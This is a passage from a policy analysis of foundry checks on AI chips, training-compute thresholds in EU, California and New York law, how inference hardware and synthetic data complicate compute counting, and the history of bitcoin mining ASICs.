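For much of this period it was unclear whether the foundry rule was still in force. When the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, some in the industry took the foundry rule to be suspended as well. Tom's Hardware describes it as suspended, while Moolenaar complained in his letter that the announcement had left it ambiguous whether TSMC could ship unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks. BIS appears to have considered the rule still in force, since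 it extended one of the rule's deadlines, and it amended the rule in November 2026.

### What changed in November 2026

The amendment is part of the rule that also restricted remote access to chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the agency wants oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries. According to the Korean trade paper ETNews, neither the foundry nor an approved packager can still clear a chip by counting its transistors if the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in China, Russia or another country on BIS's lists of concern. The same applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. These designers must now get approval from BIS or apply for an export licence.

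According to ETNews, the change targets Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia that split an AI chip into dies below the limit and order them from factories in Korea or Taiwan. It also affects honest firms, since the exemption had mainly served small designers without approved status. Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean, and ETNews expects them and Samsung's foundry to lose business.

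### Two designs put to the test

A bitcoin mining chip is small and repeats one circuit many times, with almost no memory. Suppose it measures 25 square millimetres and a foundry makes it on the same 6-nanometre process as Taalas's HC1. The HC1 has 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres, or about 65 million per square millimetre. At that density, the mining chip has

25 × 65 million ≈ 1.6 billion transistors.

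That is about a twentieth of the limit, and a chip made on a process three times as dense would still be far below it. A mining machine contains hundreds of such chips, but each has its own package, and the limit is on transistors per package.

The HC1 can serve as an example of an inference ASIC that fills a whole die. It is well over the limit, and any chip of the same density would exceed the limit if it were larger than about 460 square millimetres.

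| Who designed it | Mining chip (1.6 billion transistors) | Large inference ASIC (53 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorised designer | Cleared if the designer attests that it is below the limits | Cleared if the designer attests that it is below the limits |
| Another designer, in a country not on BIS's lists | Cleared by transistor count | Presumed a controlled AI chip |
| Designer in China, Singapore or Malaysia, before November 2026 | Cleared by transistor count | Presumed a controlled AI chip |
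| The same designer since November 2026 | Presumed a controlled AI chip | Presumed a controlled AI chip |

The last row has an odd result for mining chips. Bitcoin's mining function uses additions and bit operations but no multiplication, so a mining chip's TPP is zero. Yet if ETNews's account is complete, a foundry must now treat every new Bitmain mining chip on these processes as a data-centre AI chip because of who designed it, and Bitmain can rebut this only through a licence.

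With the inference ASIC, the factory test does better than the export score. The HC1's estimated TPP in 8-bit numbers is 2,176, too low for 3A090, but the foundry would still have to presume that it is controlled unless a trusted designer vouched for it. The transistor count also picks up SRAM, which TPP ignores. One bit of SRAM normally takes six transistors, so the 500 megabytes on a Groq 3 LPU need

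500 million bytes × 8 × 6 = 24 billion transistors,

which leaves only 6 billion for everything else before the chip reaches the limit. The cut-down LPU that would escape 3A090 might just fit under 30 billion, but its designer would have very little room.

The limit is looser for designs that put more of their transistors into arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 gets a TPP of about 15,800 from 80 billion transistors. A smaller chip with the same proportions would reach 4,800, the threshold for 3A090.a, with

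80 billion × 4,800 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 24 billion transistors.

With between 24 and 30 billion transistors, such a chip would pass the factory test although it needs a licence. An inference ASIC with less general-purpose circuitry than a GPU could reach the licensing threshold with fewer. A chip that meets the 3A090 criteria remains controlled whatever its transistor count, but the foundry would get no automatic warning. BIS could lower the limit, but the test would then catch more ordinary processors.

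The rule would have stopped Sophgo if the dies it ordered were larger than about 460 square millimetres, because Sophgo could not have become an approved or authorised designer. Smaller dies would have been allowed until November 2026, provided that TSMC or an approved packager assembled them into packages below the limit. Shipping them unpackaged to Huawei would no longer have been possible without a licence.

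### Can a regulator count every chip at the factory?

Any number of companies can design AI chips, but only a few factories can make advanced ones. BIS says it put the reporting duty on foundries because a handful of them can report on a much larger number of designers and packagers. A foundry can count chips without knowing how they work. A regulator who distrusts TPP could count advanced wafers instead, and a change in chip architecture would not affect the total.

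The present rule does not produce such a count. Foundries report the designer, product name and quantity only for authorised designers, not for approved ones, which include Nvidia, AMD and most of the large companies with in-house chips. Broadcom, OpenAI's partner on Jalapeño, is approved, so TSMC probably doesn't have to report that chip. This exemption makes sense for catching front companies, because nobody suspects Broadcom of working for Huawei. But it means that BIS gets numbers about the smaller firms and none about the chips that make up most of the world's AI compute. Extending the reports to approved designers would take little work, since TSMC already has the figures for its invoices. The designers would object that the numbers reveal their plans, and BIS would have to keep the reports confidential.

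Even a complete count of the chips would not show who uses them. TSMC recorded the Sophgo order from the first wafer, but under the name of a customer that looked legitimate. The vetting form includes questions about some of the signs that might have exposed the order, such as a customer who overpays or a freight company named as the final destination. A front company can prepare for such questions, and it can also move to another country. Southeast Asia is now a poor place to set one up, but a firm in Taiwan or an allied country that hides its Chinese owner would count as authorised until someone found out, at least until the end of December, when authorised status becomes harder to get. BIS acknowledges that it has seen persistent use of shell companies.

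The larger gap is that US rules can impose these duties on TSMC and Samsung but can't get reports from SMIC.

### Chips made in China

Chinese companies have begun to develop specialised chips, as American ones did, and US export controls give them an additional reason. A company that can't buy enough Nvidia chips or make equally good ones has good reason to build a narrower chip that runs its own models well. *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip* (Cao, 2026) describes a debate over whether China should rely on GPUs or switch to ASICs, which the big technology companies are pursuing. Huawei and the chip designer Cambricon are among the main domestic suppliers. Huawei's Ascend 910B was not an extreme case of a narrower chip, since TechInsights classes it as a chip for training.

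China's domestic chips are most competitive at inference. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes a Chinese researcher as saying that Ascend and Cambricon chips can already handle many inference tasks. An open-source project lists support for DeepSeek's V4-Pro model on several Ascend systems. The newspaper has an interest in portraying China's progress favourably, but it also acknowledges a lasting gap with the best American models and quotes an analyst who attributes part of the gap to the cost of large training clusters.

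SMIC makes its most advanced chips on a 7-nanometre process without ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, which it can't buy. It had this process working in 2023, when Huawei put a 7-nanometre SMIC chip into a phone. Making a large AI chip on it is a different matter. In a simple model where defects fall at random on the wafer, the share of good dies is

yield = e^(−area × defect density).

SMIC doesn't publish its defect density, but at an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a 25-square-millimetre mining chip would have a yield of 95% and an 815-square-millimetre AI chip would have a yield of 20%. Designers reduce the loss by adding spare cores and switching off the broken ones, but a weak process still lowers yields far more for large AI chips than for phone or mining chips. In an article on the 910C, Notebookcheck reported that Huawei had gone to TSMC because SMIC was still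 struggling with its 7-nanometre yields.

Making smaller dies is one way to raise the yield. Under the same assumption, a 200-square-millimetre die would have a yield of 67%, and a packaging company could join four good ones into a processor about as large as the HC1. *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs* (Li, 2026) describes Chinese packaging firms expanding into AI processors and startups designing chiplets, which are small dies meant to be joined. The higher yield of small dies may explain part of this investment. Better packaging in China would also have made unpackaged dies from abroad more valuable, which strengthens the case for the November 2026 change.

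Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which packaging can't supply. The 910C that TechInsights opened used an older generation of HBM from the Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. The United States added controls on HBM in December 2024, so Huawei has to use its existing stock, find a way round the controls or wait for Chinese memory makers. An inference chip with only SRAM, like the LPU, wouldn't need HBM but would use many more of SMIC's scarce 7-nanometre wafers.

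Outsiders know little about how many of those wafers there are. SMIC reported a monthly capacity of about 1.12 million wafers at the end of September 2026, up 10% in a year. That figure is in equivalents of the older 200-millimetre wafer and covers every process SMIC runs, including those for simple power and display chips, so it can't be converted into a number of AI chips. An analyst in the *Global Times* article says that new factories have expanded the supply of mainstream chips and that the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck. He adds that operators can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, which is easier for inference than for training.

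The US influences SMIC's output through controls on the equipment it can buy. These controls affect GPUs, Ascends and hard-wired chips alike, since all of them need the same machines. They limit how many chips SMIC can make but do not reveal who gets them.

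## Training-compute thresholds in European and US law

Export controls and factory checks apply to chips, while training-compute thresholds apply to models. The compute count is the same whether the developer used Nvidia GPUs, Huawei Ascends or its own chips, so a cheaper inference chip does not change the legal threshold. It can still make the threshold less effective, because models now gain some of their capability from inference, and much of that inference can run where nobody counts it.

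### The European line at 10^25 FLOP

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as a model "with systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training compute. The Commission alone enforces these duties and bases its enforcement on the guidelines, though they do not bind providers. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to fine began a year later.

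A model above the EU threshold is only presumed to be among the most advanced, and its provider can argue that it is not. The provider can't argue that its safety measures have removed the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold. Because developers plan large training runs far ahead, the Commission expects a provider to estimate total training compute before the main run starts and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.

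Providers should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Synthetic data is text that a model generates for use in training. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "parent" or "teacher" model. A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

| Work | Counted towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the parameters | Yes |
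| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training any existing weights that the developer built on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training a reward model | No |
| Safety tests and other diagnostics | No |
| Research that helps only through lessons learnt by humans | No |

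Reinforcement learning depends on rollouts, the answers a model generates for the developer to score and then use to train the model further. The Commission doesn't name rollouts in its counting rules, but they contribute to the model's capabilities and closely match its example for synthetic data. In that example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the computation for all 100.

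Oddly, the exclusions let a developer lower its compute count by publishing its synthetic data. A developer can also train a very large model that it never releases, have that model write the training text for a smaller one, and count only the compute used to write that text and train the smaller model. The research exclusion covers lessons learnt by humans, so it would not fit if AI agents ran the experiments and applied the lessons themselves, and the agents' inference might then count. The Commission probably did not have that case in mind in 2025.

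A provider's later work on its own model, before or after release, adds to the same total. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

### California, New York and the 10^26 line

The US laws set a threshold ten times higher than the EU's. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes operations used for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the version set out in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines the term in almost the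 same words.

Both laws also single out "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only these developers must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing a basic transparency report and reporting critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts estimated only a few models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations.

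| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Company test | None | $500 million revenue for most duties | $500 million revenue for most duties |
| Reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Private synthetic data | Counted | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

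Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York has since opened registration for large developers, and in November its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

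These state laws may not last in their present form. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a federal government that actively opposes state regulation of frontier AI. Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) adds that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws. Moses also notes that California's two new laws on AI audits do not require any developer to be audited, so a developer's count of its own computing operations can go unaudited.

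### Why the chip drops out of the count

The European Commission accepts two ways of estimating training compute. The first multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of its examples, a developer used 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and the Commission assumed that they achieved half of it:

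370,000 × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

If a chip were twice as fast and equally busy, the job would take half as many hours and use the same amount of compute.

The second method leaves the hardware out altogether. For a large transformer,

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. Running a token forward through the model takes two operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as much. Inference consists of the forward pass alone, so generating a token takes about 2 × P operations, a third of what it takes to train on one.

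The thresholds count an operation the same at any precision, whether on 4-bit or 32-bit numbers, whereas the US export score multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length. A developer therefore can't reduce its count or its duties by moving work to a chip with low-precision arithmetic. California and New York expressly include integer operations, which some inference chips use. EU law is less clear because its threshold refers to floating-point operations. A provider could try to leave integer operations out of its EU count, but this would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's general rule.

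Estimating compute from a chip's operations per second is difficult for hard-wired chips such as Taalas's HC1, because the company does not publish that figure. A developer can still calculate compute from the model's size and the number of tokens.

### Rollouts and synthetic data

Suppose a developer has a model write 5 trillion tokens of rollouts or synthetic data. The model has a trillion parameters but uses only 200 billion of them for each token, and these active parameters are what matter for the count:

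2 × 200 billion × 5 trillion = 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is a fifth of the EU threshold and a fiftieth of the US one. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 10% of peak speed, a plausible figure for work that depends mostly on memory, would take about 23 days to do that much computation. At 30%, the share that Etched attributes to GPUs, it would take about eight days.

Specialised chips could do the same work with much less power. Ten of Taalas's planned HC2 chips would hold a model with 200 billion parameters, all of them active. If each set of ten generated 17,000 tokens per second, as the HC1 does with its much smaller model, 100 sets would generate 5 trillion tokens in 34 days. At 200 watts per card, they would draw 200 kilowatts, against about seven megawatts for the H100s. This is a projection from the company's own figures for a chip it has not yet shipped. It also applies only to generating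 synthetic data, because the model changes throughout reinforcement learning and a hard-wired chip could incorporate those changes only through its small adapter. Programmable inference chips can do both.

The inference share of reinforcement learning depends on what one measures and how many rollouts the developer discards. Developers seldom publish the split, but the formulas above give a rough estimate. Generating a token takes 2 × P operations and training on it takes 6 × P. The last column of the table also assumes that the chips achieve 50% of peak speed in training, as in the Commission's example, and 10% when generating.

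| Share of rollout tokens used for training | Inference as a share of operations | Inference as a share of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 63% |
| One in four | 57% | 87% |
| One in ten | 77% | 94% |

The estimate leaves out the computation for scoring the answers, which is often also inference, and assumes that the developer trains on each token once. Training on the same rollouts several times would lower the share of inference. Still, the last column shows why a developer would want inference chips for reinforcement learning even if it does all its other training on GPUs.

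Leaving rollouts out can decide whether a model crosses the line. Suppose the developer pretrains the same model on 5.5 trillion tokens, then generates 5 trillion tokens of rollouts and trains on a quarter of them:

| Step | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.6 × 10^24 |
| Generating rollouts | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Training on a quarter of them | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Total | 10.1 × 10^24 |

The total of 10.1 × 10^24 is just over the EU threshold. Without the rollouts it would be 8.1 × 10^24, well below it. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, because compute is hard to measure in advance, and the total with rollouts is only 25% more than the total without them. A provider who deliberately left out the rollouts would break the rule that the estimate must reflect its best judgement, but the omission would not be apparent from the number alone.

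A regulator would have trouble finding the missing work. Pretraining occupies one large cluster for weeks or months. Rollouts and synthetic data can come from many smaller sites, on rented machines or on chips that the developer doesn't own, and little data has to travel between them and the main cluster. At four bytes per token, 5 trillion tokens take up 20 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. The machines that write rollouts must also receive the updated model. If the model is 500 gigabytes, like Kimi K2.6, and the developer sends out 1,000 updates in 23 days, the link has to carry about two gigabits per second, which is within the capacity of a commercial internet connection.

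Even an honest provider may be unable to calculate its training compute accurately. If it buys synthetic data generated by another company's model, the EU rule requires it to include the forward passes that produced the data. But it may not know how many active parameters that model has, because developers often keep this secret. If it assumed 200 billion and the true figure were a trillion, it would count only a fifth of the compute used to generate the data.

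California's SB 53 has a similar gap. It counts compute used for reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes rollouts, but has no rule for synthetic data written by a different model. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, raises two related problems. Developers who build on open-weight models often can't find out how much compute was used to train them. Alibaba, for instance, did not disclose the figure for its Qwen models. Developers can also distil a larger model into a smaller one that rivals it but stays under the threshold, and Curl suggests that the state may have to add the larger model's compute to the smaller one's. A company that trained the larger model itself would usually be a frontier developer already, so the gap matters most when a company distils someone else's model.

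Better records would help more than a lower threshold. Companies that sell inference already count tokens because they charge by the token. A regulator could require a developer to record, for each batch of rollouts or synthetic data, the number of tokens, the model that generated them and the company that ran the model. It could also require the seller of such data to disclose in confidence the number of operations per token. The regulator could then compare the developer's records with the seller's invoices. This check would not work for a developer that generated all of its data on its own chips.

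### More computation at run time

Nobody adds the computation that a finished model uses to answer questions to its training total, yet a user can often get better results from the same model by letting it reason for longer or try many times. Suppose a model finds a working way to exploit a software flaw in 5% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and the user can test each result. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

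1 − 0.95^n,

which is 64% for 20 attempts and over 99% for 100. If each attempt takes 100,000 tokens, 100 attempts by the model with 200 billion active parameters take 4 × 10^18 FLOP. The EU line is 2.5 million times higher. No number of attempts would bring the model under the law, although for this task the user now has something close to a model that always succeeds.

Repeated attempts help little when a model almost never succeeds. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, 100 attempts give the user only about a 1% chance of success. They also help much less when the user can't tell a good answer from a bad one, as with advice on a long-term plan. A stronger model can do things that a weaker one will practically never manage, so training compute still indicates something about risk. It is least reliable as an indicator for tasks where success can be checked quickly, such as breaking into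 a computer.

Inference chips affect speed as well as cost. An attempt of 100,000 tokens takes about seven minutes at Nvidia's stated speed for Llama 3.1 8B on an H200, and six seconds at Taalas's stated speed for the same model on the HC1. Separate attempts can run in parallel on any hardware, but the steps of a single chain of reasoning can't, because each depends on the one before. A chain of ten million tokens would take 12 hours on the H200 and ten minutes on the HC1.

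The EU can partly address this because the Commission has the power to designate models by capability. This works only if evaluators test models with as much computation as a determined user could afford. The model in the example would score 5% on a test that allowed one attempt.

### What a lower price does

Cheaper inference makes rollouts, synthetic data and long reasoning more attractive relative to a larger pretraining run. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the 5 trillion tokens cost about $11 million on H100s running at 10% of peak speed. If inference chips cut the price to a fifth, the same money would buy 25 trillion tokens. Generating those would take 10^25 FLOP, enough to reach the EU threshold before any training.

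Cheaper inference therefore brings more models under the European law when developers count compute honestly, but it also gives developers who want to avoid the law more reason to generate data elsewhere without recording it. The effect is weaker for now in California and New York, where reaching the threshold through data generation alone would take 250 trillion tokens.

Training-compute thresholds do not count the computation used to run a model after training. When tokens get cheaper, a company can keep a model just below the threshold and let it reason for longer, and its legal position stays the same however much it spends on inference.

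### Keeping the threshold

The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do but the most suitable one at present, since it combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily. Developers also know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, whereas they can measure a model's capabilities only once it exists.

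Two reports on the American laws also favour building on what exists. In *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, lead writer Scott Singer), Ziosi and colleagues (2026) present SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. They think California still has to choose well which companies to cover. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for similar reasons.

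Ball makes the main argument against any threshold based on the model. As the frontier advances, a threshold that covers only the largest companies today will cover small ones in a few years. Developers also update their models almost weekly, and if models begin to learn continuously, there may be no finished model whose training compute a regulator could add up. The revenue test in California and New York addresses the problem for small companies, and the European Commission can raise its threshold. Neither measure addresses continuous learning, which would also blur the distinction between training and inference that the compute count depends on.

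### Thresholds for inference

Chatham House proposes keeping training thresholds and adding controls on inference that restrict "what queries can be run, at what scale and by whom", mainly to limit rival states' access to powerful AI. Such controls would directly address the gap that training thresholds leave at run time, and companies that serve models over the internet could apply them.

A threshold for total inference would mostly measure popularity. If 100 million people each used the model in the earlier examples for 2,000 tokens a day, they would use 8 × 10^22 FLOP daily and pass 10^25 in 125 days, even if they asked only for recipes and homework help. The 100 attempts at an exploit take 4 × 10^18 FLOP, about a twenty-thousandth of that daily total. A limit for each user would track risk more closely, but a user could open several accounts, and a company would have to examine users'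 requests to tell an attacker from a biologist running a long calculation. The limit also would not apply to someone running an open-weight model on their own chips.

Inference volume may be more useful for deciding when to ask questions than for triggering legal duties. A provider could report customers whose use is very large and unusual, much as banks report suspicious payments.

### Regulating companies

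Ball would regulate the company, including all its models, research practices and security. Inference chips make this idea more attractive because a company-wide rule would cover rollouts, synthetic data and heavy internal use of a model, without anyone having to decide which operations belong to which model. His scheme is voluntary, and private bodies would certify developers in return for protection from some lawsuits, but a legislature could make company-level regulation compulsory.

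A law could use spending to choose which companies to regulate, as Michigan's House Bill 4668 would. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill would cover anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. Spending includes data that a developer bought elsewhere, which a count of the training cluster's compute misses.

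But a spending threshold, unlike a FLOP count, depends on the price of chips. The 5 trillion tokens cost about $11 million on the H100s in the earlier example, enough to pass a $5 million threshold for one model. If Taalas's claim of a twentyfold cost advantage held for this work, the same tokens would cost about $560,000. A legislature would have to lower spending thresholds as hardware improved, though inflation would be a reason to raise them. A revenue threshold such as California's $500 million would miss a young company with billions of dollars from investors but no product yet, however large its model.

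Curl proposes that California count all the computation behind a model, including an open-weight base, but cover only companies with a substantial business in developing AI. His example is Airbnb, which uses Qwen and has plenty of revenue. If Airbnb fine-tuned a sufficiently large Qwen model for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer, although nobody is worried about its AI research. His test would exclude Airbnb but still cover companies that build strong products on open models. Officials would have to decide what "substantial" means, and the test would still include a FLOP count. For rollouts and synthetic data, Curl's proposal seems the best of those made, provided that developers must keep records.

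### Dropping compute

California may move away from compute as the trigger for at least some duties. In November 2026 the governor's office released recommendations for mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment, and for state power to order an emergency shutdown. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich and Jason Goldman as the expert advisers. The recommendations are not law, and the legislature would have to pass most of them.

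A standard for every company would cover models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP that become dangerous through long reasoning or are distilled from a stronger model, but it would also reach thousands of firms that pose no serious risk. In SB 53, the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though it accepted that their models might one day need further legislation. There may also be too few qualified testers. If the state tested everyone equally, it would spend most of its effort on harmless models. It would therefore need a way to rank models, and a FLOP count is the easiest one to use before a model exists.

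The same recommendations include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Much of that work would be inference by agents that write code and run experiments, so a cap on training compute alone would not limit it. To enforce a cap on recursive self-improvement, California would have to measure how much inference a developer uses for its own research.

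## How fast bitcoin mining chips spread

Bitcoin miners replaced GPUs with ASICs in less than a year. The first ASIC machine reached a customer in January 2013, and by December ASICs were probably doing more than 99% of the mining. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a year to respond when Nvidia built chips with slower links to get round the first export controls. If inference chips spread as fast as mining ASICs did, a rule written for GPUs could be out of date before officials had finished amending it.

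### What a mining chip computes

About every ten minutes, a miner adds a block of payments to Bitcoin's public ledger and receives new coins as a reward. To do this, the miner must find a block whose 80-byte header, run twice through a function called SHA-256, gives a number below a target. SHA-256 turns any input into a 256-bit number that looks random, and nobody knows how to work backwards from the target. Miners therefore try one value after another for the nonce, a number in the header that they can choose freely.

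The target depends on a number called the difficulty, *D*. Each guess succeeds with a probability of about 1 in 2^32 × *D*. With one block every 600 seconds, the whole network must therefore be making about

2^32 × *D* ÷ 600 guesses per second.

Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, Bitcoin's software adjusts the mining difficulty based on how quickly the previous blocks were mined, so extra hardware does not produce more coins for long. Anyone can calculate the hashrate, the number of guesses per second, from the difficulty without asking miners. In July 2017 the difficulty was about 850 billion, which gives 6 × 10^18 guesses per second.

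SHA-256 suits a fixed circuit because it always runs the same 64 rounds of 32-bit additions, rotations and simple logic. Each round needs the result of the one before, but separate guesses don't affect each other. A designer can lay out the rounds in a row, so that on every clock cycle a new guess enters at one end and a finished one leaves at the other, then fill the chip with copies of that circuit.

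### From CPU to ASIC

In *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware*, Taylor (2017), a hardware researcher at the University of Washington, traces the machines that miners used. The table gives a strong example of each type, not the earliest. The energy figures are calculated from the speeds and wattages he reports, except that the CPU figure assumes Intel's rated 130 watts.

| Type | Miners used it from | Example | Guesses per second | Joules per billion guesses |
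|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | January 2009 | Intel Core i7-990X | 33 million | about 3,900 |
| GPU | September 2010 | AMD Radeon HD 7970 | 675 million | about 300 |
| FPGA | June 2011 | Board with four Xilinx chips | 860 million | 45 to 70 |
| ASIC | January 2013 | Avalon rig | 66 billion | 9 |
| ASIC | By 2017 | Bitmain Antminer S9 | 13.5 trillion | 0.1 |

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the owner can reconfigure after manufacture. FPGAs used as little as a fifth of a GPU's energy but cost more for the same speed, so they took a year or two to pay off. The first ASICs, loosely based on FPGA designs, arrived only 19 months after the first open-source FPGA design.

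ASICs were cheaper than GPUs for the same mining speed, and they also used less energy. An Avalon rig cost $1,299, or about $20 for each billion guesses per second, while the HD 7970 GPU cost $450, or about $670 for each billion guesses per second.

### One year from GPUs to ASICs

The year-end hashrates come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). The report's chart labels for 2012 and 2013 are ten times too high to fit its own growth rates, so the table uses values that match the growth rates.

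| End of year | Trillion guesses per second (TH/s) | Multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 8.9 | 76 |
| 2012 | 23 | 2.6 |
| 2013 | 10,100 | 434 |
| 2014 | 310,000 | 31 |
| 2015 | 770,000 | 2.5 |
| 2016 | 2.4 million | 3.1 |

The hashrate reached 796 million TH/s at the end of 2024 and passed a billion around the start of September 2025.

In 2013, Avalon's first batch of 300 bitcoin mining rigs could make 19.8 trillion guesses per second, about 85% of what all the world's miners managed at the end of 2012. Its rival ASICMiner planned to switch on 800 boards in February, which would have added another 17 trillion. About 350 Avalon rigs would have matched the whole network of late 2012. Their 105,000 chips, each 16 square millimetres, would have fitted on about 57 of the older 200-millimetre wafers. TSMC, which made the chips, would have had little reason to notice an order of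 that size.

If all the mining machines from 2012 had still been running at the end of 2013, they would have supplied 0.2% of the hashrate. Even if GPU owners had tripled their equipment during 2013, ASICs would have supplied more than 99%.

GPUs stopped paying for their electricity around the middle of 2013. At 300 watts for each billion guesses per second and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a GPU's electricity cost $1.44 a day for that speed. Miners shared 3,600 new coins a day, so at an assumed price of $100 a coin, GPUs broke even at a hashrate of

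3,600 × $100 ÷ $1.44 = 250,000 billion guesses per second,

or 250 TH/s. With steady growth through the year, the network would have passed that point in late May. Electricity at five cents would have bought a GPU owner less than three more months. At the November price peak of $1,242 a coin, the break-even point was about 3,100 TH/s, less than a third of the hashrate at the end of the year.

The only dated testimony fits this estimate. In July 2013 an account manager at Butterfly Labs said that "the GPU miners are dropping out" (Cryptonewz 2013), though the company was selling ASICs and its staff had a reason to say this. On this evidence, GPU mining was profitable for a little under three years, and ASICs ended that within about six months.

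### Cheap designs and shrinking rewards

A miner's income depends on its share of the network's total computing power, or hashrate. When the hashrate was 23 TH/s, an Avalon rig would have earned about ten coins a day on average, and the first customer earned about 15 on his first day. The rig had cost 108 coins when Avalon took the orders, so at the first customer's rate it would have paid for itself in about a week. By the end of 2013 the same rig would have earned about 0.02 coins a day.

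Each buyer therefore wanted the machine before everyone else had one. Taylor calculates that the difficulty rose by an average factor of 1.137 every 14 days up to 2017. A quarter has about 6.5 such periods, so a machine earned

1 − 1.137^(−6.5) ≈ 57%

of its lifetime coins in its first three months. At the growth rate of 2013 the share was about 78%. A customer who received a machine three months late lost most of its value, and Butterfly Labs was much later than that. It took orders from June 2012, planned to ship in November, and then found that its chip used four to eight times as much power as expected. Clearing the backlog took nearly a year.

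Buyers of bitcoin mining chips funded the designs by paying in advance. Butterfly Labs took more than $250,000 in orders on the first day, over half the $500,000 cost of the masks for its 65-nanometre chip. ASICMiner raised about $160,000 by selling shares on an online exchange. Its three founders started in July 2012, sent a design to the factory soon after September 22, and were mining by mid-February 2013. OpenAI took nine to 16 months, depending on the account, to send the design of its Jalapeño chip to the factory.

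The first bitcoin mining chips were cheap to make because they used older production processes. ASICMiner used a 130-nanometre process and Avalon a 110-nanometre one, both far behind the best factories of the time, so later chips could improve quickly by moving to newer processes. The Swedish firm KnCMiner reached 28 nanometres by October 2013, and other makers reached 16 by mid-2015. Each generation made the previous one unprofitable, so miners had to keep buying new chips.

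After that, improvement slowed, though the Cambridge centre reports faster gains again since 2023. Machines released in 2025 use 10 to 15 joules per trillion guesses, according to TheEnergyMag's *From Exahash to Gigawatt* (2026). By the end of 2025, mining income had fallen further, to less than $40 a day for each 1,000 TH/s. An Antminer S9 would then have earned about 54 cents a day and used 32 kilowatt-hours, so its owner would have lost money unless electricity cost 1.7 cents per kilowatt-hour or less.

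### Why so few makers survived

By 2017 Taylor had counted more than 37 attempts to build a bitcoin ASIC. He named only BitFury and Bitmain as the main known survivors at the most advanced manufacturing process. But Canaan, the company that grew out of Avalon, sold about 295,000 machines that year, according to its 2019 prospectus. The makers that the Cambridge centre names for 2024 do not include Butterfly Labs or ASICMiner, Avalon's first two competitors.

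A newer manufacturing process was not enough to keep a company in business. HashFast and CoinTerra, two American startups, released 28-nanometre machines that used more than 1.1 joules per billion guesses. BitFury had already installed large numbers of chips made on the older 55-nanometre process that used 0.8, and both startups went out of business.

Founded in 2013, Bitmain soon led the market, though each estimate of its share measures something different:

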